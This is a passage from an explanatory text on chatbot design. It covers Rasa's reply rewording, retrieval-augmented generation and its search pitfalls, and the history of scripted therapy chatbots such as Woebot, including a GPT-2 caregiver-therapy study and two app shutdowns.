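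Developers can also give up some control. Rasa has an optional feature that uses a language model to reword prewritten replies to suit the conversation. When a user wants to add a partner to a credit card, "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that" becomes "Unfortunately, I cannot help you add users to your card." The new reply is friendlier and more informative, but rewording may change the meaning slightly. A bank that needs its lawyers to approve every sentence would have to leave the feature off.

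### Retrieving facts instead of replies

Written flows suit multi-step tasks, but customers also ask questions, and a company may have thousands of pages that answer them. The usual way to answer these questions is now *retrieval-augmented generation*. As van Dam describes it, the chatbot searches the documentation for relevant passages and adds them to the language model's input, and the model bases its answer on them.

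Here the store supplies the facts, and the model writes the sentences. The store doesn't need to contain any replies, unlike Cleverbot's or a retrieve-and-refine model's. Suppose a bank's price list has the entry "Replacement card: 10 euros, free if stolen". A customer who writes that someone took their bag on the train should be told that the new card is free, even though the list doesn't mention bags or trains. When the price changes, the bank edits one line without retraining the model or searching through old replies.

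Giving the model a retrieved passage deals with the kind of guessing that the Artificial Analysis test measures, provided that the right passage exists and the search finds it. The model can then take the fee from the passage instead of relying on its training. It can still misread the passage or add a condition that isn't there, and the customer sees wording that the company hasn't approved, even though it has approved the facts.

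The search can also bring back the old problem of ignoring earlier turns. In Rasa's system, the document search uses the user's latest message as its query. "What does a replacement card cost?" will probably find the price list. If the user then asks "And if it was stolen?", the query doesn't contain the word "card" and might find a page about reporting fraud. The language model receives the earlier turns, but the only documents it receives are those found with that query. XiaoIce's remedy of rewriting the message before the search would help here too.

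Rasa also lets developers show the retrieved passage directly instead of using a model to write an answer. The customer reads the company's own words, though they may have to work out which part applies to them. For a loan agreement or the dosage of a medicine, showing the passage may well be the better choice.

### Scripted therapists

For decades, real therapy chatbots used methods similar to ELIZA's. *An Evaluation of Generative Pre-Training Model-Based Therapy Chatbot for Caregivers* (Wang, Williams and colleagues, 2021) found that most still relied on prewritten replies and made patients choose from a set of answers. Several, including one for people who drank too much, were written in AIML, A.L.I.C.E.'s language. Woebot, one of the best known, used a decision tree, in which each answer leads to a fixed next step.

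A menu prevents many misunderstandings, since the program can hardly misinterpret a patient who taps "my sister". But a patient whose trouble is with a stepfather can't say so if "my stepfather" isn't on the menu. Wang and colleagues thought menus unsuitable for therapy, where patients need to speak openly, and tried a generative model instead.

Researchers took a version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, trained it further on 179 therapy sessions with people caring for a relative with dementia, and compared its replies with the therapists'. The extra training made the replies closer in length to the therapists', but more of them contained no English words, only something like a row of question marks. With or without the training, the model was more negative than the therapists, and no clinic could have used it. GPT-2 is now long out of date, so the experiment helps to explain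 why therapy chatbots still had scripts in 2021, but it doesn't show whether they need them now.

Woebot began on Facebook Messenger in 2017 and led people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) reports that in 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the company's treatment for postpartum depression its "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but isn't an approval. The company closed the app on June 30, 2025. Its founder, Alison Darcy, told Aguilar (*What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, 2025) that it closed because of the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. A fixed script lets a regulator examine everything the program can say, but evidently that didn't make the process affordable for Woebot.

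Lazzaro (2025), in *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down*, reports that Joe Braidwood, who launched Yara AI in 2024, closed it because he came to think AI chatbots were too dangerous for people with serious mental health problems. This was one founder's judgement, and Woebot closed largely for financial reasons, so we can't infer from either closure which kind of chatbot helps patients more.
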